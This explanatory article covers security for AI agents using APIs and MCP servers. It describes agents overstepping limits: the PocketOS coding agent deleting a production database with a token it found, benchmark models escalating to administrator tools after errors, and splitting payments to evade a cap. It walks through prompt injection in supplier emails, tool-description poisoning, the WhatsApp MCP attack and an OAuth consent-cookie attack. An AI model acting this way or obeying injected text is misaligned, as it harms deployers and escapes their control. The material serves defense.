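# AI agents acting through APIs and Model Context Protocol servers: privilege escalation, non-determinism and liability

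## How an AI agent acts through APIs and MCP servers

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a software loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. A language model on its own only produces text, but one connected to a mailbox, a database or a bank account can send mail, change records and make payments, using credentials that a person or company has supplied. These connections use application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of requests that one program accepts from another. Many developers now make those APIs available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to language models.

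A company might use an agent to process its supplier invoices. The agent reads suppliers' mail and checks each invoice against the purchase order through the accounting software's API. It is allowed to pay invoices of up to $5,000 without asking anyone, and it files a note on each invoice through an MCP server that an outside firm runs. An ordinary business could set this up, since Intuit, which makes accounting software, declares its support for the current version of MCP in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*.

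### The loop and the tool call

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent works. The software adds the user's request to a set of instructions called the prompt and sends it to the model, which responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. One user request can set off many of these rounds. The final message is often the least important output. OpenAI notes that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine. The invoice agent's main output is the payment, which is made through a tool call some rounds before the model writes "I have paid invoice 2217".

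A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The model writes the request and software executes it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs, and the model determines when and how to call them, but "the model never runs anything on its own." Nobody can fix in advance which call the model will write, but the software that receives it is ordinary code, so a programmer can add a rule that rejects every payment above $5,000. If that limit appears only in the prompt, it depends on the model following it.

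A developer can connect a model to an API directly by writing a description of the tool and the code that sends the request. But every application then needs its own connector for every service. MCP replaces those connectors with one protocol that each application and service implements once.

### The path of an MCP call

MCP involves three kinds of software, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines. The host is the application that runs the model, keeps the conversation and enforces permissions. The server is a program that offers tools and data. Between them sits the client, a component inside the host that handles the connection to exactly one server, so that a host with three servers has three clients. (In practice people often say "client" when they mean the whole application.)

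When the invoice agent files a note, the call goes as follows:

1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a list in which each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. One entry might be `file_note`, which takes an invoice number and a text.
2. The host merges the lists from all its servers and places them in the model's context, the text that the model takes in before it writes anything.
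3. The model, which has by now read an invoice and paid it, writes a call to `file_note`.
4. The host works out which server offers that tool, asks a person for approval if its developers built in such a step, and sends the call through the matching client.
5. The server checks the arguments and executes the function, using its own credentials for the service behind it. Here that is the database in which the outside firm keeps the notes.
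6. The server returns a result, usually as text. The host adds it to the conversation, and the model reads it before choosing what to do next.

The message that travels in step 4 is short. Without its metadata it looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "file_note",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "2217",
      "text": "Matches order 4417. Paid $1,840."
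    }
  }
}
```

The server reports failures by the same route. If a date has the wrong format or an amount is out of range, it returns a message explaining the fault. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the host pass this message to the model so that the model can correct the call and try again. This is useful when the fault is a misplaced digit, but refusals reach the model in the same way, and it may try to work around them. For example, an agent whose $6,000 payment fails because of a $5,000 limit could try two payments of $3,000.

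The user's instructions, the tool descriptions, the suppliers' mail and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as text in the same context. Prompt injection exploits this with text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Such text can be in any material the agent reads, including an invoice, a tool description or the result of a call. Under the principles of the Model Context Protocol, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But this separation does not extend to the model's context, so a sentence from a supplier's mail can turn up in the arguments of a call to the notes server.

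The maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them by itself. They add that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, which in the specification is a recommendation rather than a requirement. Many developers do not follow it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub. Of these, 90.8% logged at least part of what happened in a call, but only 37.2% required a person's approval before a tool ran. The sample includes only public projects, so hosts with closed code may do better or worse.

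### Local servers, remote servers and credentials

A local MCP server runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges messages with it directly. It typically serves one client, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that it may have direct access to the user's system. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and serves many clients over the internet. The invoice agent's notes server is remote, so the company cannot see the program that handles its notes and depends on the operator for how that program behaves.

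Before a remote service acts on a request, it has to establish who is asking (authentication) and determine what that party may do (authorization). Programs usually handle both with an access token, a digital credential that accompanies each request and lets its holder use a service within stated limits. The token's scope is what it permits. For example, a token with the scope `files:read` lets its holder read files and nothing more. The token's audience is the service that may accept it, so a bank's server should reject a token issued for a notes server.

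Least privilege means granting only the authority a task needs. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, interprets this to mean that an MCP server's token should grant access only to what the server's tools need, and that read and write capabilities should be separate.

Authorization is optional in MCP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), remote servers that support it should use OAuth 2.1, a standard for issuing tokens on the web, while local servers should take their credentials from the settings of the machine they run on. A remote call can involve two tokens. The client presents the first to the MCP server, which must check that the token was issued for it. If the server then calls another service, it uses a second token issued by that service's own authorization system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids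 the server to pass along the first token. The company can therefore give its agent a token with very narrow permissions for the MCP server and still have little idea what the server can do at the service behind it, because the second token sets the limits there.

### Origin, scale and the 2026 revision

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. At first it connected a single application to a server process on the same machine (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Competitors soon adopted it, OpenAI in March 2025 and Google shortly after, and remote servers followed. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The fund is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects.

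By July 2026, the main software kits for building MCP clients and servers had close to half a billion downloads a month, the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced, and the TypeScript and Python kits had each passed a billion downloads in total. These figures do not measure how many agents are in use, because they count installations, and automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

The same announcement introduced the revision of 28 July 2026, which made the protocol stateless. Under the previous version, a client opened a session with a handshake, received a session number and had to keep returning to the copy of the server that issued it. Now every request includes its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can handle it. The revision also tightened the authorization rules, and according to the Model Context Protocol change list, a client that loses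 its connection during a request must send it again as a new one.

The revision makes servers easier for operators to run at scale, but it also moves some of the bookkeeping to the model. A server that needs to remember something between calls now returns an identifier, and the model has to copy it into later calls. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) presented this as an improvement when they announced the release candidate, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. If a payment server groups invoices into batches, the model chooses which batch number to write in each call, and it can choose the wrong one. The tool specification also advises servers to check on every call whether the caller is entitled to what the identifier refers to, so that knowing a batch number is not enough to use the batch.

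### What the published tools allow

The best evidence so far on how much of this activity changes anything in the outside world comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers that developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026, and used a language model to sort the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly modify something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human checkers agreed with the model's sorting about four times in five.

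Action tools made up 27% of use at the start of the period and 65% at the end. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These shares are based on downloads, which are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and the figures leave out servers that run remotely and don't need to be downloaded. Each installation of a server also counted as one use of every tool on it, so a server with eight action tools and two perception tools counts as mostly action even if agents only read with it. Action tools are still a minority of published tools, at 36%. The study shows that developers increasingly install servers that can act, but downloads don't measure how often agents act through them.

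Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together make up 18% of the tools and about 5% of downloads, so the invoice agent belongs to a small part of the field. Stein found that the number of servers able to make payments grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, roughly in step with the growth in published tools as a whole.

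### Three questions for the company

Stein's division counts the invoice agent's reading mail and looking up orders as perceiving, and its paying and filing notes as acting. Anyone who knows the mailbox address can send text to the model, and the model can move money. Before the company switches the agent on, it needs to know what the agent can do, because the tokens may allow more than the four tasks in the job description. A mailbox token issued for reading may also permit sending, and an accounting token may let its holder change a supplier's bank details as well as look up an order.

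It also needs to know whether the agent will do the same thing again. A conventional program that handles fifty test invoices correctly would treat a fifty-first of the same kind the same way. An agent's language model can write a different call when the same invoice comes in twice, so a good trial is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave later.

An agent's mistake can lead to a dispute over who pays for it. Suppose an agent sends $4,800 to an account number that a fraudster put into a supplier's email. The real supplier still wants its money. The deployer, which is the company that put the agent to work, may try to recover the loss from the developer of the model or agent product, or from the operator of an MCP server that contributed to the error. Each of them may respond that the company chose to let the agent make payments without asking anyone.

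## Listing what an agent can do and what it tends to use

An agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about by combining its tools and credentials. A company can work this out before running the agent. It is harder to predict how much of that authority the agent will use, and most of the evidence on this comes from simulations.

### Making the inventory

1. List every tool that the host places in the model's context, including tools the job does not need. An MCP server returns its whole list, so a server that someone connected for one tool may bring ten.
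2. Next to each tool, write down the credential behind it and who holds that credential.
3. Look up what the credential permits at the service that accepts it. The place to look is the service's own documentation, because a tool's description covers only what that tool does.
4. Search for credentials that the agent could reach although nobody assigned them to it, such as a token in a settings file on the same machine.
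5. Ask what the tools and credentials can do in combination.

People often skip the third step because a working credential looks like permission. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), explains that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorized there. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes tools that request more access than they need. It covers only threats with documented evidence from laboratory attacks or real incidents.

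Suppose the inventory for the invoice agent comes to thirteen tools:

| Credential | Reads private data | Brings in outside text | Sends or changes something | What else the credential permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | `search_internal_mail` | `read_supplier_mail`, `open_attachment` | `send_mail` | Deleting mail, forwarding it automatically |
| Accounting token | `get_order`, `get_supplier`, `get_contract`, `get_payment_history` | | `update_supplier` | Creating new suppliers |
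| Bank token | `get_balance` | | `pay_invoice` | Payments above $5,000, if only the host enforces the limit |
| Supplier portal login | | `read_portal_message` | | Accepting new terms for the company |
| Notes server token | | | `file_note` | Unknown until the operator discloses it |

The agent has no tool for the actions in the last column. They still belong in the inventory, because an agent that can also run commands could take the token and send the request directly.

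### Authorized calls with an unauthorized result

Privilege escalation means gaining or using more authority than anyone meant to grant. In conventional software, it typically exploits a flaw, such as a missing check. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines semantic privilege escalation, which requires no flaw. It occurs when an agent makes a sequence of individually authorized tool calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope of the authorization.

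For example, an email that appears to come from a supplier announces a new bank account. The agent calls `update_supplier`, which its token permits because suppliers do change banks. It then matches an invoice to an order and calls `pay_invoice` for $4,800, which is under the limit. Both calls pass their checks, but the money goes to an account chosen by whoever wrote the email. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Even without an attacker, an agent can make calls that each pass their checks but together do something unauthorized, such as splitting a payment to get under the limit.

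As Chu notes, access control that checks permissions one call at a time cannot detect this, because only the sequence of calls exceeds the agent's authority. The definition also depends on what the company intended, which the access tokens don't record. If the company has never decided whether the agent may change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier in the same run, nobody can say whether the agent exceeded its authority by doing both. The inventory therefore needs to list permitted calls and also state, in a few sentences, which outcomes are permitted, for example "money goes only to accounts that a member of staff has entered".

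### Counting the paths

The table gives a rough count of the risky combinations. Each tool appears in only one column. Six tools read private data, three bring in outside text, and four send or change something. The agent can follow any reading tool with any sending tool, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 read-to-send paths. Text from any of the three outside sources could steer the agent along any of those paths, which makes 3 × 24 = 72 routes.

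The job requires neither `send_mail` nor `update_supplier`. Removing these two sending tools halves both numbers, and it also breaks the bank-account fraud described above. Other removals have different effects:

| Tools removed | Read-to-send paths | Routes that outside text could steer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Two sending tools | 12 | 36 |
| Two reading tools | 16 | 48 |
| Two outside-text tools | 24 | 24 |

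Removing a source of outside text eliminates more steered routes than removing an item from any other column, because that column has the fewest items. But the agent can still follow any of the 24 paths by mistake, and an invoice agent has to read invoices to be useful. The number of steered routes falls to zero only if the company removes every item in a column.

The count is useful for comparing two designs of the same agent, but it is a poor measure of risk because it weights a balance lookup followed by a note the same as a contract lookup followed by a payment. Real tools also rarely fit in only one column. Internal mail quotes suppliers' mail, so `search_internal_mail` also brings in outside text, and an attack through it needs one fewer call.

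The count also leaves out the arguments the agent writes into a call. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a system for authorizing tool calls, distinguishes two attacks. In one, a malicious chat message leads an agent that is summarizing a conversation to fetch a private document and send it to an outside address. Removing or blocking the tools used in that attack stops it, because the task doesn't need them. In the other, the user has asked for a payment, and the attacker's text changes only the account number. The agent still calls the expected tool in the expected order, so removing irrelevant tools doesn't stop the attack. The company has to check the call's arguments against something the attacker can't write to.

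### Two shortcuts

Two rules of thumb are quicker than a full inventory. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, published the first in June 2025. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Willison blamed MCP in particular for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, but a single server can provide all three capabilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues filed by anyone, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could leak the private contents.

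Willison (2025) argued in September that removing one of the three is the only reliable way to prevent this class of attack, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to give up. Filters that try to recognize malicious text are a weak alternative. Willison's November newsletter, *New prompt injection papers* (2025), describes a study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

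The trifecta covers only the theft of data, as Willison acknowledged in the same newsletter. A fraudster who diverts a payment from the invoice agent may learn nothing confidential at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills this gap by widening the third capability. Under this rule an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
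- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable means of validation.

The invoice agent has all three, so its unattended payments break the rule. The options Meta describes for a mail assistant apply fairly well here. The company could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, though this fails if someone takes over a supplier's mailbox. It could keep the agent away from the accounts, but then the agent couldn't check an invoice. The most practical option is to restrict payments. The agent would read and match invoices, while ordinary software would pay only accounts already on file, or a person would confirm each new account.

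Meta's rule is a minimum. Meta says it does not cover the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or users who confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also applies to only one session at a time, but stored text can outlast a session. Chu describes a hypothetical helpdesk agent that finds an instruction hidden in an attached PDF and saves it to long-term memory. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. If the invoice agent ever gets a tool for reading old notes, those notes should count as outside text.

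### What agents choose without an attacker

Much of the work on controlling agents assumes an attacker. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), which proposes an access control framework, assumes that agents escalate privileges only when adversarial input from outside prompts them to. This leaves out agents that have several permitted ways to do a job and pick a more powerful one than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. In one of their examples, an agent can answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar or with one that has access to the whole workspace, including mail and files.

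Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, consists of 544 scenarios in eight fields, including business, databases and healthcare. Each scenario gives the model a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone. If the lower-privilege tools were insufficient, a model might have a good reason to choose a higher-privilege one. Yang and colleagues therefore kept a scenario only if two language models judged every tool sufficient and human reviewers confirmed that the lower-privilege tools were.

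The model has up to five turns. When it calls a lower-privilege tool, the simulation can return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The model may retry, try another lower-privilege tool, move to a higher-privilege one or stop. A scenario counts as over-privileged if the model uses a higher-privilege tool while a sufficient lower-privilege one remains untried.

Of the eleven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, six exceeded 30%, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B reached 64.9%. In the business scenarios, which are closest to the invoice agent's work, results ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B. Most models were especially likely to choose tools with administrator rights and tools that bypassed a validation or approval step. They were least likely to choose tools that affected more users or systems than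 the task required.

GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool in 53 scenarios (9.7%), usually after lower-privilege tools had failed. It chose one first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A trial run with every service working would probably have revealed only the first 5.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models, and both became much safer on a standard test of harmful agent behaviour. Over-privileged use fell slightly in one, from 68.8% to 62.5%, but rose in the other, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Every tool in the benchmark is permitted and every task is harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse. Training aimed directly at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, but few deployers can retrain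 a model. Instructing the model in the prompt to prefer the least privileged tool also helped, though less once tools had begun to fail.

### Showing the model what each tool can do

A deployer can more easily change the tool descriptions. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this on all 544 scenarios with eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). They added a short label to each description, giving the tool's privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In a scenario about changing an employee's manager, they labelled the tools that went through the normal HR process "write" with a cost of 3 or 4, and one that wrote directly to the employee database "administer" with a cost of 8.

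They compared five conditions: no addition, the labels, a least-privilege instruction in the prompt, the labels and the instruction together, and an irrelevant label giving the tool's typical response time. The first call to each lower-privilege tool always failed and a second call to the same tool succeeded. The largest fall from labels alone was 19.3 percentage points, on Qwen3.5-397B:

| Condition (Qwen3.5-397B) | Higher-privilege tool used too early | Higher-privilege tool used at any point | Task completed without one |
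|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Irrelevant label | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

The labels halved the problem by the benchmark's own measure (the first column of results), which stops counting once the model has tried all three lower-privilege tools. The other two columns are less encouraging because, with labels alone, the model tended to try each lower-privilege tool once, get three errors and then use the powerful tool, although a simple retry would have worked. Adding the instruction, which advises retrying at the same privilege level, led the model to finish many more tasks safely.

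GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with the combination. Even in the best condition, five of the eight models safely completed fewer than a third of the scenarios. The remaining scenarios include runs in which the model stopped and reported the failure, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did. For an agent that handles payments, that may be what the company wants.

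Parkinson and colleagues regard labels as an easy addition to enforcement, not a substitute for it. Their labels separated the two kinds of tool perfectly in every scenario, but labels in real use are unlikely to do so. The company should write the labels itself or take them from a source it trusts, because an attacker who can edit a tool's description can insert instructions to the model (tool poisoning).

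### When the broad tool is easier to use

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines a different source of excess. Many agents work from skills, written guides that describe the scope of a type of task and the usual tools for it. FORTIS tests ten models on email, online shopping and file management. In 600 queries the model picks a skill from a library of 20, and in another 1,543 it receives a skill and picks the tools to carry it out. Each skill and tool has one of five privilege levels, which the model does not see.

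The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill choices and on 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool choices. When the request made the needed skill nearly explicit, they picked the wrong one in only 3.3% to 16.7% of cases. For tool choices, failure rates were highest, at 75.0% to 97.8%, when a broader tool was more convenient, for example because it didn't require the model to name a particular folder or file.

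These numbers probably overstate the danger. The models only named the tools they would use, and the benchmark ran none of them. In the tool task, Li and colleagues counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, so an unnecessary but harmless lookup counts the same as an administrator's command. The failure rate also includes empty or unreadable answers, which account for 14.6 of GPT-5.5's 62.5 percentage points. The finding about convenience is still useful to a deployer. If `get_order` requires an exact order number and a general search of the accounts requires nothing, the company should expect the agent to search, and should either make the narrow tool easier to call or remove the broad one.

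### What simulated tools cannot show

Simulations can compare models under identical conditions without endangering anyone's data, but they don't measure how often agents overreach at work or how much damage follows. A company rarely gives its agent six interchangeable tools for one task, and Yang and colleagues note that their scenarios leave out larger tool collections, partly overlapping tools, and longer workflows. Real service failures are also messier than a scripted error message, and a retry may not fix them.

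The rates also depend on the setup. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues reported 55.9% over-privileged use, while Parkinson and colleagues later measured 12.9% on the same scenarios. In the later study, the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, which ended the run before it could escalate. They also ran each condition only once, with the tools in one order. A deployer can conclude that failures push many models towards stronger tools and that models differ greatly, but can't use these percentages to predict the invoice agent's rate.

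### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it erased the database and its volume-level backups with a single API call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the deletion happened on 24 April while the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

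By Crane's account, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found, which the company had not realized allowed deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises some caution, because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation. A model's later description of its reasons is more generated text and is weak evidence of why it acted. However, Railway's response confirms that an agent used a Railway token stored on disk to delete a customer's production volume.

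Railway recovered the data and acknowledged that customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while a deletion through the API took effect at once, "with no way to undo it", as Tom's Hardware quotes from the company's blog. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours. It said in a forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that the website's grace period had existed for some time before the incident. Railway is also improving how customers limit a token's scope, according to a daily.dev summary of its post, and now offers a remote MCP server that uses short-lived tokens instead of long-lived ones stored on disk.

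None of these accounts mentions an attacker. The agent met an obstacle and used the most powerful means available, much as the models in ToolPrivBench did after an error, though one incident cannot show that the cause was the same. A list of the tools PocketOS had given its agent would not have revealed the danger, because the agent found the credential itself. Before the invoice agent starts work, the company should search every file the agent can open for bank and accounting tokens. It should also check whether a deletion or payment ordered through an API gets the same delay and confirmation as one a person orders on the service's website.

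## Tracing how permissions grow through connected servers

The coding agent at PocketOS found a powerful token on disk. Authority can also grow without anyone finding or stealing a token, when one program acts on another's request but uses its own credentials. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which gave this problem its name, describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

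Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the records.

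Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". It should have used the customer's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it could not specify which applied when it opened a file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because customers could have good reasons to send output to another directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in the system directory. The compiler's code was correct until Tymshare added the permission.

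An MCP server that holds its own credentials is in the same position. Suppose the firm that runs the invoice agent's notes server keeps all its customers' notes in one database, and the server's credential covers all of it. When a call to `file_note` arrives for invoice 2217, the database can check only the server's credential, which is valid for every customer's invoices. If the server does not check whether the caller owns invoice 2217, another customer can write to it.

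The agent can also be a confused deputy, as it was when a fraudulent email led it to change a supplier's bank details and make a payment. A check can therefore be missing from a server that acts for several callers or from an agent that reads text by several authors.

### Consent given to one client and used by another

Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many client programs to an outside service, such as accounting software. The service treats all the clients as one registered application. When a user first connects, the service shows a consent page in the browser. If the user agrees, the service sends the browser to a redirect address with a one-time authorization code, which the application exchanges for an access token.

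The security guidance of the Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can exploit this arrangement. The attack requires four conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the outside service, whichever client is asking.
- The proxy lets new clients register themselves automatically.
- The outside service sets a cookie in the user's browser after the first consent.
- The proxy does not get the user's consent for each client before it forwards a request.

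For an employee who uses accounting software through such a proxy, events would run in this order:

1. The employee connects a legitimate client and agrees on the accounting service's consent page.
2. The service sets a cookie that records consent for the proxy's client ID.
3. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives an address under the attacker's control as the redirect address, and sends the employee a link that starts a sign-in for that client.
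4. The employee clicks the link. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy's authorization code goes to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token to the MCP server and can now use the accounting service as the employee.

The attacker ends up with the employee's authority. The proxy never checked whether the employee had approved this particular client, and only the proxy could have done so, because the accounting service receives the same client ID every time. At most, the employee notices a link that led nowhere useful. The best place to find evidence is the proxy's list of registered clients, where an unfamiliar client with an unfamiliar redirect address would appear.

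Nobody has measured how many servers meet all four conditions. The closest evidence is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 119 live servers that used OAuth. The team selected only servers that allowed automatic registration, and 81 of them acted as go-betweens to another service. The team did not test what happens when a consent cookie is already present.

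Zhou and colleagues found a simpler attack that needs no cookie. On 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register a client with any redirect address. An attacker then only has to get a user to click through an ordinary consent page, and on 72 servers the consent page did not show where the authorization code would go. Every server had at least one flaw, but the sample probably leans towards less secure servers, because the researchers had to leave out 316 whose owners restricted access.

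### Tokens passed on unchanged

The Model Context Protocol bans token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's token to another service. The ban is easy to break because forwarding is convenient. The operator of an MCP server in front of an accounting service can have it accept whatever accounting token the client sends and pass it along, without obtaining any credentials for the server.

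The server in this case acts with the authority of the token's owner but doesn't check which service the token was issued for (its audience). If the MCP server accepts a token issued for the accounting service, anyone who steals that token from a system that handles it can use the server to extract data. The server also can't reliably apply limits that depend on knowing the caller, such as a maximum number of requests per client.

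Token passthrough also makes requests harder to trace. If the MCP server can't read the token, it can't identify which client sent a request. The accounting service can read the token, but its log may attribute the request to the token's owner and omit the server that forwarded it.

Suppose the company later disputes a change to a supplier's bank details. The accounting log shows the invoice agent's identity, and the MCP server's log shows a call from a client it could not identify. Neither log establishes whether the agent, another program with the same token, or a thief made the change. A deployer can check for the fault in advance by sending the server a test token issued by another service, which the server should reject.

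### Servers that cannot tell callers apart

A server that obeys the ban on passthrough needs its own credential for the service behind it, and it has to keep track of whose request it is using that credential for. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines how often servers fail to do this, a fault it calls caller identity confusion. A user authorizes the server once, the server stores the result, and later calls run under that authorization whoever sends them. An attacker who finds a way to send calls to the server can therefore use the authorization without stealing a token.

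Huang and colleagues built a program called MCPAuthChecker to analyse the source code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, which they took from two existing datasets. For each tool, the program finds the code that runs when the tool is called. It follows the paths from that code to sensitive operations, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting an outside service, and looks for an authorization check on each path. If there is a check but its effect on individual calls is unclear, MCPAuthChecker starts the server and tests whether a call succeeds.

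The program found insecure authorization in 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. The study's breakdown by type of fault shows that many of these have a simpler problem than confusion between callers:

| What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|
| Makes no authorization check | 1,279 |
| Checks once, stores the result and reuses it | 242 |
| Checks while running, but relies on shared state or applies the check inconsistently | 1,639 |

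These numbers add up to more than 2,846 because some servers have more than one fault. The headline percentage is a share of all the servers collected, but the percentages in the breakdown imply that only about 5,400 received a verdict. About 53% of those were insecure. Popular servers were no safer. Of the 66 in the breakdown with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, only 23 were secure.

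MCPAuthChecker makes mistakes, but too few to change the overall finding. In tests against known answers, it missed about 8% of authorization cases in Python and 10% in JavaScript and TypeScript (recall of 92.3% and 90.1%). Its false positive rates were 4.2% and 4.8%. If the missed cases are authorization checks that the program failed to recognise, it has counted some secure servers as insecure.

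The larger uncertainty is whether an attacker could reach these servers. Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can already send calls to a server that a legitimate user has authorized, and analysed published code, not servers in use. A server that runs on one person's laptop and accepts calls from a single host may not need to check where calls come from. The 46.4% is therefore the share of servers whose code would not stop an attacker who could already reach them.

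Outsiders can sometimes reach even a local server. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw in an MCP server for WhatsApp. Before version 0.2.1, part of the server accepted requests from any program running under the same user account on the same machine. Such a program could send messages from the owner's WhatsApp account and read the owner's files, including private keys.

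Zhou and colleagues found that 3,233 of 7,973 servers on the open internet (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication. Most of those they looked into were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database, with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The service behind a confused server can't detect the fault, because every request arrives with a valid credential. Huang and colleagues give the example of a server that signs in to Slack when it starts and uses that sign-in for every call, so anyone who can reach the server can post under the company's account. A deployer can test for this by authorizing a server from one client and checking that it rejects a call from another client that has no authorization.

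### One server's description, another server's tools

Authority can also pass between servers that never exchange a message, because the model reads text from both. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this with an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a second server that the researchers ran as the attacker. The second server offered a trivial tool that returned a fact of the day.

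The description of the fact-of-the-day tool contained instructions about the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. The host placed both servers' descriptions in the model's context, and the model followed the instructions. The next message it sent went to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached. The model did not need to call the fact-of-the-day tool. Running the attacker's server in an isolated environment would not have helped, because the attack used the server's text, not its code.

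The attacker used the user's WhatsApp account through a WhatsApp server that was working correctly. The call that reached the server looked like any other call from an authorized agent. The missing check belongs in the host, which did not stop one tool's description from affecting how the agent used other tools.

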